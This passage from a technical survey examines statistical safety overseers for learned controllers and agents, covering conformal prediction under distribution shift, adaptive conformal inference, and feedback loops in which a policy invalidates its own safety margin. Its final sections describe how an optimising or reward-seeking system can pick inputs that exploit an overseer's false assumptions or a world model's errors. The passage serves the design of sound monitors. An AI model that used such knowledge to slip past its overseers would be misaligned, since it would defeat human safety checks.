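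The lower limit subtracts the same three allowances from r_i. This treats time as another input with its own slope limit. If the latest observation was made 100 steps ago at x = 1 with a residual of zero, and D = 0.001, the bound at x = 3 grows from ±1.1 to ±1.2.

For a model with a few unknown parameters, the overseer can update the feasible set recursively. At each step it enlarges the set by the most the parameters could have moved, then removes the parameter values that contradict the new observation. This is the tracking problem that Bertsekas and Rhodes solved in 1971, with the drifting parameters as the state and the drift as the disturbance.

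When the overseer allows for drift, the feasible set eventually stops shrinking. In the simplest case, the model error is a single number and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Without drift, the feasible interval is on average 0.0004 wide after 999 observations. An overseer who allows for a drift of 0.001 per step ends up with an interval about 0.034 wide, even if the error never moves. Allowing for ten times as much drift widens it to about 0.096.

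Forgetting old data is safe, since removing constraints can only make the set larger, but the overseer must still enlarge the set to allow for drift in the data that remain. Suppose the error drifts upwards by 0.001 per step and the overseer uses only the latest 50 observations, with no allowance for their age. The total drift over that window is less than half the noise limit, yet the true error is consistent with all 50 observations only about 0.1% of the time, because any one of them can rule it out.

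Kernel methods can handle drift by multiplying the kernel by a second kernel for time, such as exp(−|t − s|/τ), where t and s are the times of two observations. Old observations then gradually lose influence. With τ = 1,000 steps and exact data, a single observation at the same state leaves an uncertainty σ of 0.14 after 10 steps, 0.43 after 100 and 0.93 after 1,000.

The norm bound B must now cover a function of state and time. The error in the running example never changes, but its norm rises from 1.62 to 1.98 over 1,000 steps and to 3.97 over 10,000. Under a kernel of this type, values that stay away from zero for a long time are unusual, so they increase the norm. If an overseer keeps the old B, the norm will eventually exceed it, and the theory will no longer guarantee the error bound. Restricting the analysis to a recent window keeps the norm down.

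Someone still has to supply D or the new B. Past data can show that a proposed drift limit is too small but can't show that it is large enough. For tyre wear, engineers can use records to argue for a limit. A service that a software agent uses, however, may update overnight and behave differently from one step to the next. A drift limit large enough to cover that change would make all earlier observations useless. If the overseer can see the update in a log, it does better to discard the old observations and start again.

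### Weighting by likelihood ratios

For conformal prediction, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found an exact repair for the case in which only the states and actions change. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely input x is in use than in calibration. For a new case at x, the weights are:

> weight of calibration score i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + ... + w(x_n) + w(x))
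>
> weight placed on infinity = w(x) / (w(x_1) + ... + w(x_n) + w(x))

The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If the ratio is the same everywhere, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose we see the n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift the probability is proportional to the case's ratio, which is higher for cases that are common in use but rare in calibration. The weights equal these probabilities, so they restore marginal coverage of at least 1 − α.

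Suppose the small system spent 5% of its time at x = 3 during calibration but spends 50% of its time there in use. The ratio is 10 at x = 3 and about 0.53 elsewhere. With 999 calibration cases, about 50 of them at x = 3, the error set is about plus or minus 1.08, and the overseer correctly blocks the action at x = 3. With 99 calibration cases, five of them at x = 3, the weight on infinity for a new case there is 9%. This exceeds the permitted 5%, so the error set is infinite.

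If the calibration data contain nothing from x = 3, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that any input met in use could also have appeared in calibration. In the limit, the formula puts all the weight on infinity, so the overseer blocks every action at x = 3, including the safe ones. This avoids a false guarantee, but it amounts to a rule against acting on inputs outside the calibration data.

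Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test cases. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more between trials because weighting reduces the effective sample size. The usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives only 190 for the 999 cases above.

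*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the guarantee for the calibration set at hand instead of the average over calibration sets. In one of its examples, the ratio is 21 in a small region and about 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although only about 1% of cases in use fall in that region.

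These guarantees assume that the overseer knows the ratio. If it doesn't, it can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs seen in use and convert the classifier's probability p into the ratio p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues still got 91.0% coverage with estimated ratios. But the classifier needs a sample of inputs from use, and an overseer deciding about the system's first visit to x = 3 has none.

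Estimating the ratio can also hide a lack of overlap. One of their classifiers sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so they limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. Suppose an overseer does the same, and the classifier separates the calibration data from x = 3 perfectly. A case at x = 3 then gets a ratio of 99, and each calibration case gets a ratio of about 0.01. The error set is still infinite with 999 calibration cases, but with more than about 186,000, the weight on infinity drops below 5% and the overseer gets a finite threshold of at most 0.1 for a state that its data don't cover.

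### Fixed weights and gradual change

An overseer who can't estimate a ratio can still trust recent cases more than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved how much coverage this loses when the weights are fixed in advance. Their bound uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If each calibration case has a weight w_i between 0 and 1, then:

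> coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w_1 d_1 + ... + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + ... + w_n)

Here d_i is the total-variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores and that of the same list with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. The theorem covers changes in dynamics and noise as well as in states. If nothing has changed, every d_i is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

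The bound compares scores, so changes that don't affect the model's errors don't weaken it. If the small system moves from the lower half of the range between 0 and 1 to the upper half, all its states are new but its residuals have the same distribution, so the bound loses nothing.

The usual choice is to weight each data point by ρ^age for some ρ below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and 20 points for ε = 0.001. If instead the system changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρ^k, which for the same ρ is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

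A smaller ρ discounts old data faster, but when the record is long, the weight on infinity is about 1 − ρ, and the threshold is infinite if that weight exceeds α. An overseer with α = 0.05 therefore can't use a ρ below 0.95, and the best provable loss under drift is 40ε. With α = 0.001, which was each step's share of a 5% budget over 50 steps, the best provable loss is 2,000ε. Strict safety targets are therefore practical only when the system barely changes, because they require a long memory.

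In the running example, suppose the model error between 0 and 1 jumps to 0.3 and the overseer uses ρ = 0.99. Coverage is zero for the first five predictions because the new scores don't yet have enough weight to move the threshold. After 100 steps, the threshold is about 0.39 and coverage has recovered to about 94%. The guarantee, which allows a coverage loss of up to 37 points, is far too pessimistic by then, though not at the start.

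Total variation also does not measure the size of a change. In the running example, the residuals at x = 1 lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = 1.4 the model error is only 0.2, but the residuals lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the total variation distance is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A slope limit would have widened the error set by 0.2.

Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations of a linear system and set a coverage target of 90%. They compared ordinary conformal prediction with a version that weights each observation by 0.99^age. In a third version, they also gave recent data more weight when training the model.

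| | Abrupt changes: coverage | Average width | Gradual drift: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 83.8% | 3.73 |
| Weighted calibration | 88.4% | 6.83 | 88.8% | 4.29 |
| Weighted calibration and training | 90.6% | 4.13 | 90.7% | 3.45 |

Updating the model gave better coverage with narrower intervals than adjusting the error set did. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, coverage rose from 85.2% without weights to 89.3% with both kinds of weights. All these figures are averages over time, and the unweighted method's coverage dropped steeply right after each abrupt change.

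### Assuming the size of the shift

Distributionally robust methods give bounds that hold for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version by Cauchois and colleagues, which replaces α with a smaller value that is safe for any shift up to that size.

The calculation is simplest for total variation. A shift of distance d can lower the coverage of a fixed threshold by at most d, so calibrating at a failure rate of α − d is enough to keep coverage at 1 − α. Suppose the small system's share of time at x = 3 rises from 5% to 8%, a distance of 3 percentage points. The ordinary threshold of 0.1 then covers only 92% of cases. Calibrating at 2% instead of 5% raises the threshold to 1.02 and the coverage to about 97%. If the distance is 5 points or more, no finite threshold is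 guaranteed to cover 95% of cases.

The overseer has to choose d before the shift happens. Gibbs and Candès point out that the setting of Cauchois and colleagues provides no data for estimating it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues raise the same problem with controllers built on such methods, which need to know the set of possible distributions exactly. It is also hard to derive a limit such as "at most 3 points of total variation" from facts about forklifts. A robust threshold is most credible when the overseer can name the change it expects, such as a doubling of night-time traffic, and calculate d from it.

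### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès's own method makes no assumption about the shift. It watches whether each error set contained the outcome and adjusts the failure rate for the next one:

> α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

The variable miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the error set and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ is set to 0.005. With α = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which widens the next error set. A hit raises α_t by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

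The proof is pure bookkeeping. When α_t drops below 0, the error set is infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. When it exceeds 1, the error set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But α_t is also its starting value plus γ times the accumulated difference between target and misses, so this difference can't grow without limit. After T steps:

> |share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

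With the values above, the right-hand side is 191/T. The method therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most 24% over 1,000 steps, and it needs about 19,000 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target.

The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, but it doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A robot could predict correctly in empty aisles and miss at every forklift, and the guarantee would still hold if forklifts accounted for 5% of steps. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

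In the small system, the misses can cluster. Suppose it starts at x = 2 with no noise, and the overseer has 99 calibration cases from states between 0 and 1. The state climbs to 2.90 in five steps, and all five predictions miss, which lowers α_t from 0.05 to about 0.026. The threshold rises only from 0.095 to 0.097. The model predicts 2.32 for the next state, so the overseer allows the action, and the state goes to 3.28, over the limit of 3.2. Adding the five large residuals to the calibration set would have raised the threshold to 0.70. The upper bound on the next state would then have been 3.02, still under the limit, so the overseer would have allowed the action anyway.

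With a step size ten times as large, α_t would have fallen below 0 after two misses, and the overseer would have blocked the third step. But in ordinary operation, two misses within 19 steps would also make the overseer block everything for a while.

Blocking an action also prevents the overseer from seeing its outcome and checking whether the error set would have contained that outcome. The overseer can score only the actions that go ahead, including any substitute for a blocked one.

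Gibbs and Candès's main example is predicting how much share prices fluctuate from day to day. With a fixed α, coverage for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fell far below the 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near the target when averaged over two-year windows of 500 trading days. An average of 90% over such a window still permits 50 misses in a row, which may be tolerable for an investor with many holdings but hardly for a robot working around people.

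*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds for shorter stretches of time, using a method that also tunes its own step size. Unlike a similar earlier bound from Gibbs and Candès, these don't require a known size of shift, a particular statistical model of the data or a prediction model that is never retrained. But interpreting them as bounds on coverage requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with α_t, an assumption that fails when a system jumps to a state unlike any before.

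### Checking a published safety theorem

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* uses adaptive conformal inference to protect simulated robots when mass, friction or gravity changes between episodes. The shield estimates the new dynamics from recent transitions, predicts the next state for several candidate actions and discards actions whose safety margin is too small.

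The paper's theorem limits the long-run rate of safety violations to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the target miss rate (2% in the experiments) and ε allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The proof requires each prediction error to stay within the radius with probability at least 1 − δ. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't guarantee this, because it controls only the share of misses over time.

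A slightly weaker conclusion still holds. Under the paper's other assumptions, a violation requires either a miss or a step with no safe action, so the long-run violation rate is at most δ plus the share of steps with no safe action. This argument requires no guarantee about individual steps. It works even though the shield picks the top-ranked of several candidate actions, because the method scores the action the robot actually takes.

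Adaptive conformal prediction gives only a long-run error rate. At a rate of 2%, a robot could hit something 20 times in 1,000 steps, and all 20 collisions could happen in the minute after the floor becomes slippery. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that controllers using adaptive conformal prediction generally lack probabilistic guarantees. That seems right for harms that an overseer must prevent every time, though a long-run rate may be what the overseer wants for small harms that add up, such as wear or wasted energy.

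### Driving beyond the training data

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan and colleagues let vehicles leave the region covered by their model's training data if the error bounds widen enough. They weight calibration cases by distance instead of age, giving a case at distance d from the planned state and action the weight ρ^d. A network predicts the shape of an error ellipsoid, and the weighted conformal threshold sets its size. The controller keeps the tube formed by these ellipsoids clear of obstacles and adds every new observation to the calibration set.

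They compared this with a controller that has no safety margin and with one that uses a ball of the same shape everywhere. In one simulation, the training data came from two separate strips of ground, and the car had to cross the gap between them, where its steering and acceleration behaved differently.

| | No margin | Ball | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10 runs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average closest distance to the obstacle | 1.32 m | 1.38 m | 1.46 m |
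| Computing time per step | 54 ms | 131 ms | 130 ms |

In simulated runs where a quadcopter met unfamiliar downward acceleration near an obstacle, the ellipsoid method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the controller without a margin succeeded in 4. One of the ellipsoid method's two failures was a numerical problem, not a collision. The results favor the ellipsoid method, but the samples are small. Even zero failures in 10 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

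In another test, the car was on unfamiliar ground throughout. The prediction errors were outside the ellipsoid at first, but gradually came back inside as new observations arrived. Recovery was faster with 2,250 initial calibration cases than with 4,250, presumably because each new observation had more influence when there was less old data.

The theory limits the loss of coverage by assuming that the distribution of scores changes by at most a fixed amount of total variation per unit of distance. Srinivasan and colleagues call this assumption practical, but it is hard to reconcile with their others. Their true system has no noise, so the error at any given state and action is a fixed number. The total-variation distance between two different fixed numbers is 1, however close they are, so the assumption, taken literally, fails for nearby states with slightly different errors. The proof also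 uses Barber and colleagues' theorem for fixed weights, but the weights here depend on where the calibration cases lie, and Barber and colleagues say that such weights need conditional distances instead. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

### Correcting a world model while it runs

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to world models that predict latent states from camera images. At each step, a safety filter measures the distance between the last predicted latent state and the one encoded from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter searches within it for the latent state with the worst safety value. If that value is too low, the filter hands control to a backup policy. A cap calibrated on whole trajectories limits the radius.

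They compared it with three other filters. LatentSafe uses the world model's predictions as if they were correct. UNISafe, described in the previous section, treats disagreement among several networks as a sign of danger. ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold when the learned safety values are inconsistent with one another.

In a simulation, a car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's networks kept agreeing with one another because they had all learned the car's slower speed. ACoFi's values also stayed consistent because they came from the same wrong model. The car hit an obstacle under both filters. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

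A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

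UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in a simulated task with similar disturbances, in which an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. But it often stalled and left the task unfinished. The dustpan replays couldn't reveal this stalling because they followed recorded actions.

Prediction error is a more direct signal than disagreement among networks, but it is available only after the model has made a wrong prediction. The car had time to turn after entering the fast zone, but in the small example, a system that starts at x = 3 exceeds its limit on the first step, before there is any error to learn from.

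Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps at which the latent error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real robot, the limit over T steps is 45% plus 17/T, or 56% for a ten-second run of 150 steps. This limit is guaranteed only with a probability of at least 75%. Capping the radius also reintroduces the assumption that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones, which a shift is likely to violate. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

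## Monitored systems that adapt

The shifts in the previous section came from outside the monitored system. The system can also cause a shift itself, because its choices determine which states and actions the world model has to predict.

In the mildest case, the policy changes because the bound changes. For example, an overseer widens its error set and blocks one aisle of a warehouse, so the robot takes another, where the model may be less accurate. An optimiser adapts more strongly because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can look best simply because the model overrates it. This happens even if the optimiser has no information about the overseer. The hardest case is a system that has such information and acts on it. The overseer then has no grounds for treating the system's choices as random draws from any distribution, and needs a bound that holds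 for every choice the system could make.

### How using a valid bound can make it false

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a continuous-time counterexample with one state x, which must stay at or above 0, and one control u. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The model therefore gets the direction of the control's effect wrong, and its error, −(2 + x)u, grows with the strength of the control.

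Each run starts at a random x between 0 and 1 and lasts 2 time units. During calibration, the policy always sets u to −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x rises, so every run is safe. The largest error on a run is 0.3 × (2 + final state), which lies between 0.85 and 1.39 depending on the start. The threshold that covers 90% of runs is

> r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 × e^0.6) ≈ 1.34

This bound is correct for the calibration policy. An engineer now builds it into the controller as a safety margin. The controller may let x approach 0 only gradually, even if the model is wrong by 1.34, which leads to the rule

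> u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x

The controller chooses the permitted value closest to −0.3.

| | Calibration policy | Policy with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Control u for x between 0 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Largest model error on a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | at least 2.68 |
| Runs with errors within 1.34 | 90% | 0% |
| Safe runs | 100% | 0% |

The margin makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction, and pushing harder increases the error. Even a run that starts at x = 1 crosses zero after about 0.63 time units.

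Recalibrating under the new policy makes things worse. Every run passes through x = 0, where the control equals the margin and the error is twice the margin. The next threshold is therefore at least 2.68 and the one after that at least 5.35, but every run is still unsafe.

A model that gets the direction of its control wrong is an extreme case, and a single test would reveal the error. But models whose errors grow with the strength of the control are fairly common, and any of them can produce a milder version of the same loop.

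### A budget for the next change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a repair that works in rounds. In each round, the engineers run the current policy many times, record the largest model error on each run and compute a conformal threshold q, which covers only that policy. If they can show that, from any given starting state, switching to the next policy raises the largest error by at most M, then whenever the old policy's largest error is at most q, the new policy's is at most q + M. The starting states come from the same distribution in every round, so q + M covers the new policy at least as often as q covers the old one. This step is called adversarially robust conformal prediction, with the change of policy as the adversary.

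They also allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 200 runs, a permitted failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence, q is the third-largest error recorded.

The budget M depends on the next policy, which depends on the next margin, which depends on M. To break the circle, they assume that the largest error changes by at most κ times the change in the margin. The next margin is then the smallest r that satisfies

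> r ≥ q + κ × |r − current margin|

With κ = 0.3 and a current margin of 2, a measured threshold q of 1.5 gives a new margin r of 1.62, and a q of 2.2 gives 2.29. If κ is 1 or more and q is above the current margin, no r satisfies the condition. In the counterexample, κ is at least 3, because at x = 1 an extra unit of margin adds one unit of control and three units of error. Engineers who knew this value of κ would find that no new margin was valid, and so would not rely on a false one.

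To calculate κ, they need Lipschitz constants for each part of the system:

> κ = U × [E_u + (E_x + E_u × P) × (G_u/Λ) × (e^(ΛT) − 1)], with Λ = G_x + G_u × P

Here T is the horizon, U limits how fast the control changes with the margin, and P limits how fast it changes with the state. E_x and E_u limit how fast the model error changes with state and control, and G_x and G_u do the same for the real system. All runs must also stay in a bounded region where these limits hold. The exponential arises because a small difference between two policies leads to different states, which lead to different controls, and so on.

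As an illustration, let E_x and E_u be 0.1, G_x be 0, and the other constants be 1:

| Horizon T | κ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 4,405 |

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins converge, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is less than 1. With a larger κ the margins may still converge, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Only the shortest horizon in the table has a κ below 1/3. The safety guarantee for a single round requires a correct κ but not convergence.

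The repair brings back the slope limits that conformal prediction had avoided, including limits on the real system, which are the hardest to justify.

In one simulation, a robot crossed a maze with 17 round obstacles. The target was to cover the model error on 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered 66.8%, a margin recalibrated every round without a budget covered 87.2%, and the repaired version covered 99.8%. All three kept every run safe, including the two that missed the target. In a second test, on an inverted pendulum, even the margin calibrated once performed well.

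For the maze, the researchers set κ to 0.3. The worst-case formula would put it above 100, because the robot's ordinary steering law and the horizon of 12 already make the exponential factor about 1,000 or more. The researchers suggest estimating the sensitivity from calibration data when the formula is too cautious, but such an estimate can miss a narrow steep region, as can the slope estimates discussed under set membership.

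### People who react to the policy

The same approach first appeared in work on planning around people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a calibrated distance from it. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so if the engineers shrink the distance, the car drives differently, the pedestrian walks differently, and the data used to calibrate the distance no longer apply.

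The planner starts with a distance known to be safe, for example 2 metres, and uses it to plan a route. It drives the route, records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and calculates a new distance from the results. It then adds an allowance for how much the new plan could change the pedestrians' paths. If the initial distance is valid, this method guarantees safety in every round, whereas an earlier iterative method guaranteed it only after its plans had converged, which might never happen.

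The allowance assumes a Lipschitz bound on how the pedestrian reacts to braking, which is hard to believe for someone deciding whether to cross. If braking 0.1 m/s² harder makes a pedestrian cross instead of wait, and this changes their later position by 3 metres, the Lipschitz constant is at least 30 metres per m/s². Changing the braking by 1 m/s² would then require at least 30 metres of extra distance.

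### Searching for the model's mistakes

An optimiser can make a bound fail even if the model and the world stay the same. If 100 equally good actions have independent, normally distributed model errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the action that the model rates highest is overrated by 0.25 on average. With 10,000 actions, the average rises to 0.39. An error set of plus or minus 0.196 contains the error 95% of the time for any action picked in advance, but misses it 92% of the time for the top-rated of the 100 actions.

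*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in published world models that predict latent states from images. In the main test, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones around those, and repeated this 30 times. The researchers executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

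The success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the standard 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In a longer search, the success rate fell to 28% after 60 iterations. The final plan after 30 iterations failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Exploitation of model errors was common but not universal across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that the researchers tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six on at most 8%.

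The failures in the two-room task came from a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the model had learned both rates. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. After the model was retrained on corrected positions, the planner succeeded 82% of the time.

Tian and colleagues tried several scores for spotting failing plans, including the predicted cost and the distance from the training data. No score computed from the model's prediction alone separated failing plans from successful ones much better than chance. The planner had selected both kinds because they appeared to reach the goal. An overseer that judges a plan with the planner's own world model faces the same difficulty.

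Their remedy is a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. It raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. But it gives no bound on the error, and it lowered the success rate of some planners that had rarely exploited the model.

Learning a policy inside a world model carries the same risk as planning with one. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, discard simulated experience when several networks disagree about too much of it. In a driving simulator, their agent earned 27% more reward than the standard method it was based on and drove 28% further. Its crash intensity was also 25% higher, so the filter did not make the driving safer per metre.

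#### Is exploitation unavoidable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the policies can vary freely. If a small change to a policy raises the real reward but lowers the predicted one, the model wrongly ranks the original policy above the changed one. If no such change exists, real and predicted reward always rise together, and the model ranks all policies correctly. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

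The wrong rankings may be trivial, so the paper also asks when a model and reality can disagree by more than ε in both directions. Let δ be the largest total-variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, and let the reward be between 0 and 1 per step. Such disagreements are impossible if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps it looks ahead, is at most

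> H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, the horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so a model 100 times as accurate can be trusted for about ten times as many steps. For a system without noise, however, any error makes δ equal to 1, and the horizon is two steps.

This theorem is less of a problem for overseers than for planners, because a planner needs the model to rank policies correctly, while an overseer only needs every allowed action to be safe. If a valid error set covers all the available actions, the check still works even when the model ranks them badly.

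### Limiting how far a policy can move

An overseer can also restrict the policy. The weighted conformal prediction described in the previous section assumes that the new inputs don't depend on the calibration data. A learning system violates this assumption because it uses past results to choose what to try next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem, called feedback covariate shift, in which the data determine the policy, which then determines the next data.

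Fannjiang and colleagues formalised this in 2022 for a single round of optimisation, and later work extended it to many rounds. The corrected weight of a case is the probability that it came last, over all orderings of the data under the policies in use. If the past policy was fixed, this reduces to the ordinary likelihood-ratio weight. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because even 20 cases have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings.

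These methods give error sets for a policy that someone has already chosen. Using the error sets to choose the policy invalidates them again, because the choice favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore calibrate the choice of policy directly. They start from a safe policy with known action probabilities and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The policy they deploy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

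> min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β the optimised one. In this invented example, action C causes harm half the time and the others never do:

| β | Action A | Action B | Action C | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 or less (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
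| 60 or more (optimised policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

An overseer can enforce such a policy by rejecting proposals at random. With β = 2, it would accept every proposal of A, 60% of the proposals of B and about 3% of the proposals of C.

To find β, the method starts with a very small value and increases it step by step. At each step it reweights the harm recorded so far to estimate the harm under the new policy, and it counts the unseen next case as the worst possible. It stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance α. If B is the largest possible loss, the theorem guarantees

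> expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s

where s is the average relative change in the chosen β when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the guarantee is 9.75%, nearly twice the tolerance.

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which data points to collect, and some choices broke a constraint. The method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets, and in some cases the learner's final predictions were more accurate than without the limit. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. With moderate control, which tolerated over 60% infeasible proposals, the best sequence it found was slightly better, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. That rate is acceptable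 when an infeasible proposal only wastes a simulation, but not when the failures are harmful actions.

The method needs no world model, slope limit or noise limit, so it is attractive for systems that are hard to model. But it requires a safe starting policy and the true probability of every action under both that policy and the new one. For a language-model agent that reasons before it acts, the probability of a command is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly. The environment must also be stationary. If other people or programs respond to the new policy, as the pedestrian does, the old data no longer show an action's effects.

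The theorem also assumes the exact weights, but the experiments used approximations. It bounds only the average risk over possible calibration sets. Guo and colleagues approximate the weights differently and aim for a bound that holds with high probability for the policy actually chosen. They prove this bound only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so the proof gives little assurance about the first few rounds.

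### Bounds that hold for any choice of inputs

Suppose the system in the running example can choose its state x between 0 and 4 before continuing, and is rewarded for choosing the highest state from which the overseer lets it continue. An overseer with the conformal threshold of 0.095 permits states up to 3.88, so the system chooses 3.88 and moves to about 4.55, far over the limit of 3.2. If it had chosen at random, the overseer would have let it exceed the limit only about 26% of the time.

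An overseer with the set-membership bound and the correct slope limit, K = 0.5, permits states up to 2.69. From there the next state is at most 3.1, so the bound holds whatever the system chooses. With the incorrect limit K = 0.2, the overseer permits states up to 3.2, and the system moves from there to about 3.66. A system choosing at random would expose the false assumption about 9% of the time, while the reward-seeking system exposes it every time. An assumption that fails in a few unusual states may therefore be good enough for a system that seldom reaches them, but not for one that has a reason to seek them out.

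The true model stays in the feasible set whatever inputs the system chooses, but the set may not shrink. Suppose the next state is θ₁x + θ₂a plus noise, with θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.3, and the policy always sets the action a to −x. The overseer can then learn only the difference θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5 from the data. If the overseer also knows that neither parameter exceeds 1 in size, the next state before noise for the unfamiliar combination x = a = 1 could still be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. This policy is ordinary feedback control and involves no intention to hide information. A system that adapts can therefore leave the overseer with a correct bound that is too wide to justify approving any new action.

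#### Kernel bounds and past noise

Kernel bounds differ in whether they allow the system to choose its inputs in response to earlier noise. The 2017 bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan allows this because it requires the noise to be well behaved given everything that happened before. Such bounds are called self-normalised because they measure the accumulated noise relative to the inputs the system chose. Safe optimisation depends on bounds that allow adaptive inputs. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tune a quadrotor by choosing each new setting based on all earlier results, and require the safety constraints to hold with high probability over the whole sequence.

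The newer probabilistic bound from Reed and colleagues is tighter, but it assumes that the noise is independent of the past. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a weighted sum of noise values, which requires weights that don't depend on the noise. The weights depend on the inputs, so the proof in effect treats the inputs as fixed.

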